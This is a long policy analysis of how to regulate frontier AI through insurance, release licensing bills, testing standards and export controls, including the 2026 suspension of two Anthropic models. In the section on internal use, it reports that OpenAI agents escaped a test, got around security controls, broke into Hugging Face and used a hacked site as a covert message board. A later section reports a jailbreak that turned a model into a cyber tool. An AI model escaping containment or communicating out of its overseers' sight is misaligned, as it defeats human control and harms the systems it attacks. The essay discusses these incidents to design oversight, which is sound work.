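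Nuclear safety specialists regard this as an unusually successful case of self-regulation, but it is weak evidence that Price-Anderson improves safety. The mutual mainly covers damage to the operators' own plants, which the act doesn't address. The institute could also rely on a regulator with the power to revoke licenses. It once forced out a plant owner's top executives by leaking damaging information to that regulator. The act is a good model for raising money from an industry, but a legislator shouldn't expect the same layers to improve safety without inspections and a regulator.

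### Where frontier AI differs from nuclear power

Frontier developers are few enough to form a pool, but each would have to contribute far more than nuclear operators do per reactor. Ten developers would each owe $1.5 billion to match the nuclear pool, or $50 billion to raise the full $500 billion for the blackout. According to CSIS, a July 2026 report by AIUC and others suggests about $500 million of private insurance and a pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. That would pay for many serious accidents but only a small part of the blackout.

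CSIS objects that a nuclear accident happens at one known site under one regulator, whereas a faulty AI model could fail in thousands of businesses at once. This is a serious problem for insuring the businesses, but less of one for insuring the developer, which is a single policyholder. It is harder to decide which events the insurance should cover. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion in losses. If a foreign government attacked the grid, the blackout victims could face the same dispute, so the statute should specify whether state-backed attacks are covered.

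Insurers also have much less evidence for pricing AI risks than nuclear ones. Nuclear disasters are rare, but reactors change slowly and engineers understand how they fail. A developer may replace a frontier model within months. AI losses so far have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Neither helps insurers much in pricing the risk of a blackout. Trout finds that insurers cope reasonably well with dangers they have recognized but can't measure precisely, and badly with those they never considered, such as the September 11 attacks. Reports of attempted grid attacks would therefore help insurers even before a large loss.

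The comparison with nuclear power is weakest for open-weight developers. A utility can recover its premiums by selling electricity, but a developer that gives its model away may have no revenue from it. An insurer can inspect a reactor every year and stop covering a badly run one, but it can't inspect or recall downloaded copies of a model. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make the developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving those copies, or models derived from them, for five years after release. An insurer would have to set the premium for all five years before the release, without knowing who would use the model or how they would change it.

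A pool that collects money after a disaster may get nothing from a developer without revenue, so such a developer would have to pay before release. Compulsory cover would in practice ban many of these developers from releasing open-weight models, while a company like Amazon could pay for it from its other businesses.

### What insurers offered in 2025 and 2026

American insurers were mostly preparing to stop covering AI while scholars were proposing to regulate it through insurance. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that W.R. Berkley wanted to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A standard exclusion for generative AI became available for general liability policies in January 2026. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year, and that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of the requests by April.

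A filing doesn't always mean that cover has ended. AIG, for instance, obtained the option to exclude AI but said it had no plans to use it. But in July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers were preparing to exclude AI risk and that the publisher of the standard forms was drafting exclusions for AI agents. By November, the exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and most clients hadn't checked theirs, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Some British insurers instead began to cover AI explicitly (Law360, *UK Carriers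 Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*).

Specialist AI insurance exists, but its coverage limits are low. Armilla offers up to $25 million per client for errors such as a model's false statements, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. AIUC also requires clients to pass an outside audit and quarterly tests, which is part of what Trout wants insurers to do. The largest reported cover for a frontier developer is OpenAI's, at up to $300 million, which is less than a thousandth of the blackout's cost. That policy might pay nothing for a blackout, since Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, insurers that they would own themselves, but these would add no outside money unless they passed some of the risk on to other insurers.

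The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about insuring AI are exaggerated because they expect a dedicated market to grow, as one did for cyberattacks. The cyberattack insurance market took about 20 years to develop. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) suggest catastrophe bonds as a quicker source of money for extreme risks. Investors in these bonds earn interest in ordinary years and lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

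Most calls for compulsory insurance have come from researchers and insurers. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require liability insurance, modeled on the rules for nuclear power. Stetler (2025) proposes in *Reinsuring AI* to add an industry pool for routine losses and federal reinsurance for extreme ones. Dattani (2026) argues in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* for a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards on its members. The Future of Life Institute's summary of its bill warns of harm too large for any insurer to cover, but does not list a requirement to carry insurance.

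A law that requires developers to carry insurance should name the disasters that policies must cover. Otherwise, developers could comply with policies that exclude, say, a blackout. If the law required $20 billion of cover immediately, developers might find no one willing to sell it, and the law would block releases whatever their risk. The required amount could instead start near the most that insurers now offer and rise on a fixed schedule. Developers could make up the difference with proof of assets or prepaid contributions to a pool.

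## Designing a license for model releases

Damages and insurance leave the decision to release the grid model with its developer, or at most with the developer's insurer, whereas a release license gives it to the state. A licensing law has to specify which models need a license, whether the license covers use inside the company, who tests the models, what standard the models must meet and who has to prove that they meet it. It also needs rules for late tests, appeals and withdrawal. Four federal bills published between July and December 2026 address some of these choices, but none has become law.

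### From the 2023 proposals to the bills of December 2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to revoke the licenses. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI supported licensing in the same period that the EU rushed to cover generative models and the first global summit on AI safety took place. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license companies developing models such as GPT-4. Congress never adopted the idea, and the federal government later opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

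The same two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have created a testing program in the Department of Energy and fined developers at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced model without taking part. But the bill set no minimum score, so the grid model could have done badly on every test and still gone on sale, as long as its developer cooperated.

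The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as a separate bill on July 23, 2026, only seven weeks after the draft, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. In November, Trahan released a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act in July. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published its text on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service.

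| Bill | How the government would control a model | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs approval before release, and independent verification organizations do the checking | Introduced December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies test models before internal or external deployment, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release | Discussion draft, December 2026 |
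| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations evaluate models, and the government can block dangerous ones but sets no binding safety standards | Released November 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security can order a shutdown in certain emergencies | Unveiled July 2026 |

Only the MONITOR Act creates a full release license, under which a developer needs government approval for every release. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE and FRONTIER bills let the government stop a model but don't require approval for every release.

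Bills that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, when the next Congress begins, will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173. A kill switch has some Republican support too. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, favored one for models that "go rogue".

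### Which models need a license

A license can cover a company or a model. Aviation uses both kinds, since an airline needs a certificate to operate and each type of aircraft needs its own approval. A company license, as in the 2023 Senate framework, lets the state stop a careless developer from releasing anything. But it doesn't establish whether a particular model can black out a city, so a law aimed at dangerous releases needs to require approval for each model.

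The drafter can decide which models to cover by the computing power used in training, the size of the developer, or what the model can do. The July version of the FRONTIER Act varies its duties with the size of the developer. Its Republican cosponsor Scott Franklin said it focuses on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Size is easy to check, but a small company could train the grid model. A test of the model's abilities would catch this, though only if the company ran it and reported the result honestly. The best license would probably use both size and ability. It would cover every new model from the largest developers, and any other model that scored above a set level on a published test of, say, attacks on industrial control systems.

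The dangers a license covers matter as much as the developers it covers. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert help with four kinds of weapon but leaves out hacking directed by a human. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Trahan's office, 2026) adds a cyber category to that clause, so a blackout that criminals planned with the grid model's advice would probably count. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the November revision also adds catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that trains its own more powerful successors.

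Developers change hosted models often. Requiring a new license for every change would give the regulator more applications than it could handle, but never requiring one would let a developer get approval for a weak model and then train it to attack electrical substations. Aviation regulators address this problem by requiring new approval for major changes to an aircraft. For AI, three changes seem major enough to require a new license: retraining that raises the model's score on a dangerous ability by more than a set amount, giving the model new powers to act (such as unsupervised internet access), and publishing the weights of a model that the regulator approved only as a hosted service.

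### Internal use and the Hugging Face break-in

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test. Lieu's office identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) said hundreds of agents coordinated with one another and got around security controls. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had already hacked a German website in May and used it as a message board, and that OpenAI officials knew about it for weeks before the public did.

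A license required only for release would not have prevented the break-in. The agents were working inside OpenAI, and the harm would have been the same if the company had never planned to sell access to them. Such a license would also not cover weights stolen before release or models that a company uses only for its own research.

The bills handle internal use differently. MONITOR requires approval before release. SAFE goes furthest, because its evaluators would test a model before the company deployed it even internally. It would also let CAISI require developers to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a set level of human oversight, so CAISI could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. The July text of FRONTIER defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a model's development, storage and use, so its audits and reports could extend to unreleased models.

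The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act present it as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, and *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it the same way. Lieu's office says the bill would also address future incidents in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue". The agents at OpenAI were being tested, so the final text should make clear that "deployed" includes agents under test.

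SAFE's approach still leaves a problem, because nobody can test a model without running it, and these agents escaped during a test. To prevent another escape, a drafter needs a rule about the test itself, such as keeping the test machines physically disconnected from the internet until evaluators have checked what the model can do. The license for internal deployment would come later, when the company wants its agents to work on live systems.

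### Who runs the tests

Government evaluators have no reason to please the developer, and they may know things about the power grid that the company doesn't. In its comments on one blueprint for federal approval, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that private assessors would have to start from scratch. Government testers would have only about five frontier laboratories to cover, and the institute thinks their testing could be faster and more independent.

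MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent verification organizations instead. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes this approach. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, he argues that rules fixed in statute can't keep up with the technology, but that a competitive market of verifiers can, if they are held accountable for real-world results. Such a market may develop whatever Congress does, because the White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

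Competition between verifiers is risky if developers can choose among them. Suppose each verifier has an 80% chance of recognizing that the grid model is dangerous. If the developer could quietly try five of them, and their mistakes were unrelated, there would be a 67% chance that at least one would pass the model. The law should therefore have the regulator assign the verifier, or at least require that the regulator receive every result, including those from tests the developer abandoned.

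Evaluators paid by developers may also feel pressure to pass their models. In 2026, Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress that would let laboratories pay their evaluators so long as payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results" (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). This rules out a bonus for a good result, but an evaluator that fails a client's model may still lose the client. If developers paid a fee to the regulator and the regulator paid the evaluator, that pressure would mostly disappear.

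The trade group NetChoice objected that the outside audits in FRONTIER's predecessor could expose companies' trade secrets, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Having evaluators work on the developer's premises, as SAFE proposes, reduces that risk because the weights and records never leave the building. But working there every day could make the evaluators more sympathetic to the company, so the agency would do well to rotate them.

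### What standard a model must meet

The standard for granting a license determines which mistakes the system makes. Suppose developers apply to release 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It blocks 8 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, and lets 2 dangerous ones through. More than two-thirds of the blocked models are safe, even though the test is fairly accurate, because far more of the 200 models were safe than dangerous.

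The regulator can make the same test stricter by flagging models at a lower score, which catches more dangerous models but also blocks more safe ones. The table assumes that releasing a dangerous model does $500 million of harm on average, as with the grid model, and that wrongly blocking a safe one costs $20 million, from a two-month delay at $10 million a month.

| Setting of the test | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked | Cost of both errors |
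| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient (catches 50%, wrongly flags 1%) | 5 | 2 | $2.54 billion |
| Middle (catches 80%, wrongly flags 10%) | 2 | 19 | $1.38 billion |
| Strict (catches 90%, wrongly flags 30%) | 1 | 57 | $1.64 billion |

With no test, the ten dangerous models would do $5 billion of harm, so every setting in this example is better than no test. The middle setting is cheapest, but that depends on the cost of a dangerous release and the cost of a mistaken refusal. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one stops one more dangerous model and blocks 38 more safe ones, which is worthwhile only if a dangerous release costs more than 38 times as much as a mistaken refusal. The strict setting would be best if each mistaken refusal cost $10 million, and the lenient setting would be best if each cost $100 million.

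Open weights also favor a stricter standard, because the developer can't recall them. If being unable to recall them doubled the harm from a dangerous release to $1 billion, the strict setting would become the cheapest. The law could reasonably require a higher standard for publishing weights than for hosting the same model.

The number of errors also depends on which models need a license. If a quick screen exempted 100 of the safe models, the middle setting would wrongly block 9 models instead of 19 and catch just as many dangerous ones.

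A statute can set the standard in several ways. It can forbid a specified ability, such as writing a working attack on a substation for someone without training. It can forbid models that are substantially more dangerous than those already available, a comparison OpenAI used in its reasoning about gpt-oss. This comparative test avoids refusing licenses to models that add little danger, but each approved model becomes the baseline for the next, so a series of small steps could lead to a very dangerous model without any release failing the test. Or the statute can require only that the developer follow good procedures, which is easier to check but gives the regulator less information about the model.

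SAFE would have the government set the standards. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked Senate leaders for that as a minimum (ARI, 2026). The July FRONTIER text refers to "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", but someone still has to decide what is acceptable. If the revised bill has no binding federal standard, developers may be unable to predict when the government will use its power to block.

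Anthropic's draft sets a much higher bar for blocking a release. The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale in California's definition, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The grid model would probably pass. A blackout is foreseeable, but a 1-in-1,000 chance of one is hard to call imminent before release, when nobody has planned it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson had earlier told Politico, which first reported the draft, that it contained sensible policies the company had advocated since June. An imminence requirement suits an emergency order against a model already in use, but it excludes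 most of the cases that a license is supposed to catch before release.

### Who has to prove what

American law requires a drug manufacturer to show that its product is safe and effective. A license like MONITOR's naturally puts the same burden on the developer, since the developer is asking for permission. If the government instead has a power to block releases, it must justify using that power. The difference matters most when there is little evidence, as is usually the case for a new model.

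But the amount of proof can matter more than who has to supply it. In the example, 5% of all the models are dangerous, compared with 8 of the 27 (about 30%) that fail the middle setting of the test. If the government had to prove a model was more likely than not dangerous, as in an ordinary civil suit, a failed test would never be enough and all 8 would go on sale. Making the developer prove its model was more likely than not safe wouldn't help, because a model that failed the test is still about 70% likely to be safe.

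The law should therefore state how much risk is tolerable. For example, it could allow a license only if the evidence put the chance that a model was dangerous below 2%. Models that passed the test would qualify, since only 2 of 173 are dangerous, and those that failed would need further evidence. Real evaluators won't have such precise figures, but they can still follow an instruction to refuse a license when there is substantial doubt.

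The developer should at least have to produce the evidence, because it knows how it trained the model and has the results of its own tests. If it withholds a test result, the regulator should be able to assume the result showed that the model is dangerous.

### When the evaluator misses its deadline

A deadline protects developers from an agency that never decides, but Congress has to choose whether a developer may release its model if the agency misses the deadline. American drug law has tried both rules. Under a 1938 statute, a new drug could go on sale automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. In 1962 Congress changed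 the law so that a company has to wait for the FDA's approval, however long it takes.

Suppose the evaluators have time to test only half of the 200 models. If untested models are approved by default, 6 dangerous models are released instead of 2, because 5 of them are never tested. If untested models are refused by default, only 1 dangerous model is released, but about 105 safe ones are blocked, most of them untested.

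An intermediate rule would suit AI better than it suited drugs. Once the deadline passed, the developer could offer the model as a hosted service, with close monitoring and a limited number of customers, but could not publish the weights until the evaluators finished. If the late test found the grid model dangerous, the developer could withdraw it. Early hosting would be too risky for a model that might help someone make a lethal pathogen, since one successful user would be enough to cause the harm, so the evaluators should be able to suspend the deadline when early results are alarming.

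Deadlines can also make decisions worse. Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. It also matters when a deadline starts. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators must report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment, but that rule doesn't limit how long the assessment takes.

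### Appeals

If the regulator denies a license, the developer can normally ask a federal court to overturn the decision as arbitrary or contrary to the statute. Judges reviewing a technical decision look mainly at whether the agency followed its own rules and explained its reasoning, and they don't rerun the tests. A developer that thinks the test was wrong therefore needs an appeal inside the agency, heard by evaluators who weren't involved the first time. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, SAFE's sponsors promise "due process" without giving up strong oversight, and such an appeal would be one way to provide it.

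The appeal should use a more thorough test than the first one, which is feasible because the second evaluators would have only the 27 blocked models to examine. Suppose they repeated the original test instead, the errors in the two rounds were unrelated, and any model that passed the second time could go on sale. About 17 of the 19 safe models would pass, along with between one and two of the 8 dangerous ones. At the costs used above, releasing these models would save about $340 million in delay but do about $800 million of harm.

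If only developers can appeal, courts will review mistaken refusals but not mistaken approvals, and the agency will learn to err toward approval. The law could also let state attorneys general or operators of critical infrastructure challenge an approval. To prevent long delays, it could require them to file within a few weeks and show a specific danger.

### Suspending and withdrawing a license

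The regulator may learn after release that it should not have licensed a model. Under American administrative law, an agency must normally give a license holder written notice and a chance to fix the problem before withdrawing the license, but it can skip these steps when public safety requires faster action. The Federal Aviation Administration uses such powers to suspend or revoke certificates immediately. The holder can then appeal to a separate board, which must decide within 60 days.

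An AI statute could follow this pattern. The regulator would suspend the license at once if the model was helping with an attack or had escaped its developer's control, and would use the slower procedure if the developer had missed a report or a scheduled retest. The statute should also let the regulator withdraw a license from a developer that hid test results, even if the model has done no harm.

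Most of SAFE's provisions would not take effect for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. Its emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but they stop a dangerous model only after someone has noticed that it is dangerous.

The Kill Switch Act applies only to this stage. The bill, described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), would let the government directly order a company to shut its model down. When the Commerce Department acted against two Anthropic models in June 2026, it had to use an export law, which Lieu's office calls awkward. In the blackout, a shutdown order would cut off the attackers only if they were using the hosted version. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would combine a power to block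 models with a duty of care for AI companies. Under that duty, the developer could owe damages even if an order came too late.

### Objections about capture, delay and capacity

Critics of licensing often argue that established companies will use it to keep out competitors, a suspicion that OpenAI encouraged by supporting a license in 2023. A $5 million review costs a developer with $50 billion only 0.01% of its assets, but it could bankrupt a startup. Supporters can reply that the bills focus on the largest developers and that fees can rise with revenue. These answers address the cost of applying well, but they help less if companies influence the standard itself. Hashim criticizes Anthropic's draft on this point, arguing that a developer is seeking a standard that regulators could rarely use. To resist that kind of capture, Congress could require the regulator to publish its reasons for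 each decision and bar its evaluators from working for developers for some years after they leave.

Delay is the more serious objection, because it affects safe models that pass as well as those that fail. At $10 million a month for each model, a two-month review of all 200 would cost $4 billion, as much as the test saves by stopping 8 dangerous models. A two-week review would cost about $1 billion and leave the public with a large net benefit. The review therefore has to be quick or run alongside the developer's own tests, which is easier if the evaluators are already inside the company. Foreign rivals also keep working during the review. If open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind in hacking ability, a two-month wait uses up a good part of an American developer's lead.

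Quick reviews require enough qualified reviewers. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that an approval requirement is effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Without them, licensing could be worse than useless, because the public would trust approvals based on little testing. The FDA had a similar shortage until 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and approvals became much faster. Congress could fund AI reviews the same way and phase in the requirement, starting with the few most capable models. If it won't fund the evaluators, a narrower power to block models on specific evidence would mislead the public less than a general license.

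### Free-speech limits on licensing releases

American courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", meaning rules that require official permission before people speak or publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. It held that a censor must quickly either approve a film or go to court and prove its case for stopping it, and that the court must rule promptly. A developer could argue that publishing weights is publishing information, so a release license must meet at least the same conditions. A federal appeals panel accepted a similar argument about encryption code in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), but the court later withdrew the opinion.

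The government would reply that it is regulating what a model does. People don't read model weights for their ideas, and a regulator can test whether the grid model can open circuit breakers without judging the developer's opinions. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit system for large events in public parks without requiring all the *Freedman* safeguards, because the city wasn't judging what people would say there. The Court still required clear standards and access to a court. A license limited to specified physical dangers fits that precedent much better than one that also covers misinformation or offensive answers, because the broader license would have the regulator judging speech.

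Even true prior restraints are not always forbidden. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, because the possible harm was so great. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A developer could cite the case to argue against holding back a model when equivalent weights are already online.

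*Freedman* conflicts with the drug-law approach, in which the applicant has to prove safety. A drafter can reduce the conflict by splitting the burden. The developer would have to supply the test results, and a regulator that refused a license would have to defend the refusal in court within a few weeks. The statute could also apply these protections only to the publication of weights, where the claim to free speech is strongest. Running a hosted service that carries out attacks on substations for its customers looks much more like conduct than publication. Limiting the protections to weights would be hard to reconcile with the case for a stricter safety standard for open weights, because the releases that most need checking would also be the hardest to refuse.

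## The US license requirement on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Congress has never enacted a release license for AI models, but for 18 days in June 2026 the Commerce Department came close to imposing one on two Anthropic models. It acted under export-control law, which normally governs what American companies may send abroad.

### From the announcement of Mythos to the withdrawal of the order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, warned about its hacking abilities and held it back from wide release. The announcement led to an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could give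 the government up to 30 days with such a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in its section on the framework authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It gave Mythos 5 to a few partners for defensive work and released Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, to the public. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

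Three days later, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's main demand, that Anthropic obtain a license before giving either model to any "foreign person", in any location. The term covers anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, with a few exceptions such as refugees, so it included some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

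Lutnick relaxed the requirement on June 26. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes the second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of named organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore became available again before Fable 5. This order makes sense because officials could vet a short list of organizations but not the general public.

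On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The specific terms of the commitments are secret, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*.

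In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick warnings about serious flaws in safeguards, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard. The order concerned two existing models, but through these commitments it also gave the government a say over later ones.

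### How an "is informed" letter works

The Export Administration Regulations require licenses for exporting certain goods, software and technical information. Commerce usually publishes a rule listing what needs a license. It can instead send a single company an "is informed" letter requiring a license for specified transactions, effective immediately and without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has often sent these letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and public rules often follow. The letter to Anthropic did not bind competitors with equally capable models.

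Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The second allows Commerce to require a license when an export might be diverted to military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thinks the models' reported hacking ability gives the concern about diversion some factual basis. But it found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person worldwide.

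The regulations don't entitle a company to a warning or a hearing before such a letter takes effect. The company can then apply for the license, and the government is supposed to grant the application, deny it or refer it to the president within 90 days. The company can also appeal, generally within 45 days, to the under secretary who runs Commerce's export bureau, but the requirement stays in force unless that official suspends it. The under secretary works for Lutnick, who signed the letter to Anthropic.

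A company has fewer grounds for challenging an export control in court than it has with most agency decisions. The 2018 act exempts export controls from the ordinary rules on judicial review, so arguing that a decision was arbitrary isn't enough. The company would have to show, for example, that Commerce exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution.

Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. Under the act, a willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The civil penalty for each violation is up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is more. If the government counted each foreign user as a separate violation, 10,000 users could bring $3 billion in civil penalties. A court might not count that way, but the risk helps explain why Anthropic shut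 off everyone instead of trying to separate foreign users from the rest.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer crosses the border. The government's legal case is weakest on whether this counts as an export.

Export law covers some transfers inside the United States. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the country is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If a model's weights are controlled technology, this rule would probably apply to a foreign employee who works with them directly. A control limited to weights would not affect ordinary users, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that it could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the model.

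The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the government's theory "a considerable stretch" when applied to ordinary users. These users never see the weights or the source code, and Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it. Three Commerce opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, also treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law doesn't cover it.

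Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes the broadest argument for the government, that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern. The government could also point to distillation, in which a foreign laboratory asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned about this. The Harvard essay replies that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover that version.

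Rozenshtein's narrower theory is that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. If a foreign attacker received working code from the grid model, it would be reasonable to call that an export. But this theory supports a ban on all foreign access only if the developer's safeguards can't separate the dangerous answers from the rest. Lutnick's letter also targeted the models as a whole, without naming any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

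Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later, which probably left the court nothing to decide. A legislature that wants to restrict foreign access to hosted models should therefore write that power into law instead of relying on the word "export" to cover it.

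### A security risk, a minor flaw or retaliation

In his letter, Lutnick mentioned the danger of military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere using the models, but he gave no evidence for it. David Sacks said that a company trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that made the model work as a cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. The company that found the jailbreak was Amazon, whose chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed on the warning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate, although it also develops its own models.

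Anthropic considered the flaw minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some software and fix any flaws. It later confirmed that Fable 5 had found several vulnerabilities this way and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit.

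If those tests are right, the order did little to stop attackers, who could have used Kimi instead. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only what Amazon had reported, not everything the jailbreak might unlock. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the department that issued the order, so its opinion of the old safeguards makes the emergency harder to understand.

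The suspicion of retaliation comes from an earlier dispute, in which Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, the government designated the company a supply-chain risk. After the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

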